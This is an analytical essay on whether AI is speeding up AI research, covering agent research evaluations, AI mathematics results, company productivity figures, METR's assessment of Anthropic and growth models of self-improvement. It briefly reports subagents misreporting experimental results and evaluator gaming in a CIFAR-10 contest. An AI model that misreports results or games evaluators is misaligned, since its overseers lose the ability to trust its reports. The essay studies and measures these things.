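Anthropic tested a narrower kind of research judgement using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. In these sessions, from January to March 2026, the researchers were investigating open questions such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

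With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real. But the sample makes both models look better than they are, because it contains only moments at which the researcher went wrong. Similarly, if two equally good chess players were compared only on moves where the first had blundered, the second would look much stronger. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but could assess the model's suggestion only by how promising it looked, because nobody had carried it out.

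Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge did not simply favour its own model family. However, both samples were selected by how well the researcher had done, which biased the first towards the models and the second towards the researchers.

The two results together give a rough idea of the overall balance. Suppose that a share s of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, and that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. The model's suggestion would then be better in a share of cases equal to

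0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

This exceeds one half only if s is above 0.68, so Mythos Preview would have better judgement overall only if researchers went astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. Real decisions are not so neatly good or bad, but the model seems unlikely to have overtaken Anthropic's researchers by April 2026. It could still be useful as a second opinion, if researchers can tell which of its suggestions to take.

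### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave each agent a research question and left the rest of the work to it. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a "shadow evaluation".

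They chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. AI-written papers have passed it, including one from Intology's Zochi system at a major language-research conference in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The first question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate its personality into traits and control each one. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that detects, without access to the correct answers, when changes in the incoming data have made TabPFN less accurate. The alarm also had to use a distinctive property of this type of model.

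Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, and a separate GPU budget. It could use the internet and ask several AI tools to review its drafts.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
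| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

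When those ideas failed small first experiments on artificial or hand-picked data, the agents rejected them and never returned to them with a stronger test. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the step from a few failures to that conclusion "a huge leap".

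More criticism would probably not have helped the agents. Their own AI reviewer had already raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent and exceeded the nine-page limit in both papers. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

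Kirgis and colleagues found no significant evaluator gaming, whereas Fulcrum did in the CIFAR-10 contest. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some subagents misreported results, but the main agent caught all five cases before they reached the final draft.

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in that it found and used a real dataset with the right kind of change. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and produced nothing new.

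The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they declare this bias. The study also has no human comparison. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computation, so the result shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that a researcher would have done better in six days.

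The results also depend on which models were tested. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 fairly because Anthropic limits the model's help with frontier AI development. Claude Opus 5.5's results in TasteVal suggest that newer models may do better.

### Mathematics, where checking is exact

Mathematicians also have no score to measure their progress as they work. An unfinished proof doesn't count as a partial success, and there may be no way to tell how close it is to working. But mathematicians can state the problem exactly, and a finished proof is either valid or not.

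Under these conditions, AI systems have far exceeded experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. This is more than were resolved in 1992–2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four.

The largest single release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computation, which Leech et al. very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

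One of the papers, which took more effort than usual, proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude. Pagel recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

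These systems do more than search for counterexamples, a search that would resemble the optimization tasks. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Some of the proofs recombine known ideas in ways that impressed the people who had them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, which he calls "deeply creative". The paper on the weaker Riemann result presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Recombining known ideas can therefore be enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for generations.

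Exact checking makes this possible even though the model produced a paper on only about 9% of the 4,000 problems. Suppose it had instead answered all of them, 372 correctly, and a referee had accepted every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. The referee would have accepted 372 correct answers and 363 wrong ones, so just over half of the accepted answers would have been correct.

A computer check avoids this, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems. For the weaker Riemann result, a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only a nine-line statement instead of a 199-page paper.

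### How far this carries over to machine learning

Some machine-learning research is mathematics, and AI systems can advance it in the same way. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the October release, includes a lower limit on the memory and data that certain learning problems require, and a new bound on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. The bound shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25. The previous exponent was 2.3713. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, and the new result lowered it by about fifty times as much.

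This will not speed up training any time soon, because methods with such low exponents are typically faster only for impractically large matrices. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses to follow once people understand the new ideas.

Most questions in machine-learning research are about what will happen when someone trains a network, and answering them takes an experiment. Experiments are expensive and their results are noisy. In METR's speedrun test, they took most of the agents' money, and some apparent gains disappeared on a rerun. Unlike a proof, which holds wherever its assumptions do, a method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, as happened in Anthropic's production test.

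Even a precise score that is easy to measure may not be enough for AI to speed up progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries up to August 2026. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities rose most sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, disclosed six in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. Mathematics had probably sped up as well. But seven measures of optimization, including the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, showed no clear acceleration.

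The note calls this a puzzle and suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that the tasks may suit language models differently, or that AI companies may be keeping their best methods secret. The results have also changed since August. The matrix exponent was one of the seven measures, and the NanoGPT record has fallen to 6.7 seconds.

The main disagreement is over how much of AI progress depends on work that nobody can score. Anthropic argues that little of it does, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Anthropic also thinks judgement may improve with further training, as other skills have.

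Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, is less confident. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), he says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He considers verification the main gap, even though Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopts. People also chose the problems in mathematics, so AI's results there do not settle the argument. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post that anyone can ask a question, such as what the average colour of a rock is, but that finding a fruitful one is hard.

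Better evaluators for open-ended research could extend AI's success beyond mathematics. Wen and colleagues expect building them to become the main bottleneck, ahead of proposing and testing ideas. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations are a possible start, because they recognised many of the flaws that experts saw. But they reviewed only poor papers from the agents, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of the agents' papers and the human originals would help show whether they can tell good papers from bad.

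## Is AI already speeding up the companies that build it?

A benchmark measures what an agent can do on one kind of task. The rate at which a company improves its models is closer to what recursive self-improvement means in practice, because it depends on everything that goes into them, including open-ended work that nobody can score. That rate is also harder to interpret, because people still direct the research and AI companies keep adding staff and compute, which could speed up progress even if their AI tools were useless.

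AI tools can also save a lot of work without speeding up the company by the same amount. Suppose a new training method takes four weeks of programming and four weeks of experiments. If agents make the programming eight times faster, the project takes four and a half weeks instead of eight, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Most figures that AI companies publish describe single activities such as programming, but METR has tried to measure the speed of a whole company, Anthropic.

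### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. But the share doesn't show whether the company is working faster, because it would be just as high if engineers spent all the time they saved checking Claude's work.

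The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years at a constant rate. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In late 2025, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code. By mid-2026, many thought it was about as good, though opinions differed.

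Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, even allowing for the rest of the job. Economists often model output as a product of inputs, each raised to the power of its share in the work. If coding's share is a third and the other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If Claude needed twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code would rise only fourfold, and output in this example would be 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as high. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

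Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the estimate is very unlikely to hold for the whole job. A fourfold gain across the whole job would mean that Anthropic could do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of the tasks that agents do well.

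People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a trial described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so we can't infer much about current productivity from the result, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup.

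METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

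Finished projects provide more concrete evidence. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so it did not save the company four years on its main projects. And as agents produce more code, human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

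### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal a year earlier.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the staff's. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures running time and is not equivalent to three extra researchers. An agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

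The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI per day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the median climbed steeply from about $150 in late July, and guesses that employees had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may come from a higher price per token.

Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had grown a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. Posts have declined in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, which is better evidence that agents replace human help. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where these requests have moved. One support team has stopped holding office hours.

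The agents still depend on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write. Compute is another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the analysed training workloads, the number of processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for processors.

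OpenAI concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but does not estimate by how much. It expects a smaller gain in overall progress than in coding speed or the number of experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

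The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. A result of 1.9 would mean that scores now rise 1.9 times as fast, for example by 19 points a year instead of 10.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
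|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

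METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including those models could be misleading.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, to place it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that explanation much less likely, and they raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published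 with an earlier model. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on interviews and on evidence they could not publish. Some experts had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

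METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. News reports often omitted this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scores on a benchmark index could start rising twice as fast while models improved more slowly at open-ended research, where Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did poorly.

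### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this a guess, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus.

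If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast. Without AI, it would move at 1.2 times its old pace, and 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to test far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up far more than the company as a whole. Even by her reasoning, making researchers 12 times faster would not make progress 12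 times faster.

A change in training methods, without any automation of research, could account for some of the rest. Epoch AI finds that three of its four measures of AI capability have sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, while its later period contains only models from the reasoning era.

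METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might do so soon. People at Anthropic are working faster with AI's help, but the company is still far from a closed loop in which models build their successors.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state where redactions affected its conclusions, but not what was redacted.

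Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a company that has found a faster way to train models would not want to describe it to competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. Readers have only a benchmark index consistent with almost any figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR's assurance that the redacted evidence supports a figure near 2.

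METR's assurance carries some weight because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, as one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. It also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read the same data differently. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without making any secrets public.

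METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other resources.

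In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

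In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, believes the company has already met it.

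Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. In its August statement, as Benzinga describes it, Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI. The threshold compares current progress with past progress and requires only that AI plausibly explain the increase. If METR's October estimates are right, Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, but its total progress has doubled. In that case, "not yet a factor of 2" and "the threshold has been crossed" could both be true.

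The baseline is also debatable. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used a fixed period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had progressed faster at some point before then, reaching the threshold would require faster progress than METR estimated. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

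A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot settle whether progress has passed 2. But the policy also applies if Anthropic *expects* such progress. With a central estimate just below 2 in the summer and models still improving, Cotra's reading is reasonable. The company's public wording in August conveyed more certainty than its private estimate supported.

### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

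Anthropic's commercial interests could bias its figures in either direction. Tom's Hardware points out that the June figures were self-reported, unaudited and published days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it benefits when people believe that they work, but it also has a safety threshold at 2, which gives it a reason to report a number below that. METR's assessment is less exposed to these interests, although most of the underlying data came from Anthropic.

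A developer can raise its score on a benchmark index by training its models more heavily on similar tasks, without making them equally useful for other work. METR suggests that Anthropic may do less of this than its competitors, but part of the measured acceleration would still be false if the company had begun to do more of it after October 2025. Anthropic's index also depends on fewer, harder tests as models approach full marks on the older ones. The measurement problem extends beyond this index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

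Public discoveries provide a check that does not depend on a company's data. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. They found that discovery had sped up in security and probably in mathematics, but they saw no clear change in optimization, the closest of the three to the work of improving AI models.

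That result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's acceleration but does not contradict it. Anthropic's researchers have models that the public lacks and far more compute than most speedrun contestants. The timing also differs, since METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026, two months after those public data end. The largest recent step in the NanoGPT speedrun came later still.

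## Do improvements make the next improvement easier?

An AI company can double its speed and then stay at the new speed indefinitely. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next ones come sooner, and a long series of gains does not show that this is happening. In one run of autoresearch, Karpathy's program for overnight experiments, an agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones. According to the web essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, these cut the time needed to train a model to the quality of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But the agent itself did not change, so nothing it found made it better at finding more improvements.

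### A model of the feedback

A simple growth model makes the difference precise. It is a version of one that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which builds on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing it needs to reach a given capability. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A. Then

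growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort makes progress 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of A divides the productivity of the same effort by 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5.

The sign of λ − β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

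| λ − β | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 years |
| 0 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, so even the slowing loop achieves a great deal. In the first row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. No real process can do that, so some limit outside the model would have to slow the doublings.

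### How experiments can prevent an explosion

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not give them more of it. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If AI doubles the labour and the compute stays the same, effort rises only 1.4-fold. The exponent in the growth model becomes λ/2 − β. With the values above, it falls from 0.2 to −0.2, which means a slowdown instead of an explosion.

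The limit is stricter if labour cannot replace compute at all. If a cluster can run 100 experiments a week and each idea takes one experiment to test, having 1,000 ideas instead of 100 only gives researchers a better choice of what to test.

Nobody knows how far labour can replace compute in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a model of this substitution to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got different results. The answer depends largely on whether larger models require larger experiments. If they don't, more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs and loosens the bottleneck, but if experiments must grow with the models, the bottleneck could tighten.

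In practice, the supply of compute is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Better AI also earns money that can buy more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, but the economists expect it to be slower than the one through software.

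### What the economists conclude

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who wrote the paper with seven other economists, summarised it in a July note for METR (2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to runaway growth or full automation. They ask instead whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration", which would continue without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because an automated company would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

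In the paper's September version, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is λ/β in the model above. When progress is steady, this equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The effect of AI capability on research effort, for which there is almost no evidence.
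- The effect of software efficiency on capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in the paper's units.

Cunningham and colleagues could not measure the second quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be. They got 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

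The economists' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude has since made them four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%. The economists think the staff's estimate is too high. Research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because experiments take up part of the work.

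However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain. They cite several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and each gives a different answer if research effort triples every year:

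| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

With the last estimate, an effect of 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose", and it cannot show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

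A November pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to measuring the missing quantity. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. By the economists' figures, this speedup would meet the 15% threshold only if Fable 5 scored less than about four points above Opus 4.6 and all other research sped up equally.

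Even a real acceleration might be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that process could make the whole twice as efficient. In addition, some algorithms help only in large training runs, so a company might discover methods it lacks the compute to use. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

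### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Cotra works in the opposite direction. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and infers that its researchers must be working about ten times faster, as if each lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from each researcher becoming a team of ten, because a team would lose time to coordination.

Cotra first assumes that progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. She uses a range of two to three for this software speedup, partly because AI may not account for the whole acceleration.

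The second assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally in improving software. If compute stays fixed, labour must then grow with the square of the gain, so a twofold gain requires four times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers must keep getting faster just to hold the new pace, so Cotra raises her figure from a range of four to nine to "maybe" ten.

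The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting case is a doubling of progress, with software supplying half of normal progress and labour counting for half of research. Only the final row includes the last step.

| Change to the starting case | Labour speedup required |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| AI makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast | 2.6 |
| AI makes overall progress 3 times as fast | 25 |
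| Software normally supplies two-thirds of progress | 6.3 |
| Labour counts for two-thirds of research | 5.2 |
| Labour counts for one-third of research | 27 |
| Experiment compute is twice its old trend | 4.5 |
| Software has improved at triple speed for six months | 81 |

The answer depends most on the assumption about how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If research effort had to triple every year to keep software improving steadily, as the economists' figures suggest, then six months at triple speed puts software a year ahead of schedule, and effort must be three times as high to make up for the harder ideas. If labour alone supplies that increase, it must rise another ninefold, from 9 to 81.

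No one at Anthropic reports anything close to an 81-fold speedup, so software progress has probably sped up less than threefold, or only recently, or with the help of extra compute. In the same model, Cotra's figure of ten fits software progress running at twice its old rate for about five months. Her estimate is plausible, but small changes in the assumptions could halve it or multiply it several times. Anthropic's informal staff polls, which average 12, only loosely support her estimate.

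Kwa's guess is much lower. He expects AI to double overall research output when each researcher is about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's second step alone would give a similar figure, so most of the difference between their figures comes from her other two steps.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so companies have a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. His argument concerns research compute, whereas METR ruled out only training compute as the explanation. If he is right, the loop depends on a continued supply of chips, and limits on research compute would slow it.

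### From a faster pace to a rising one

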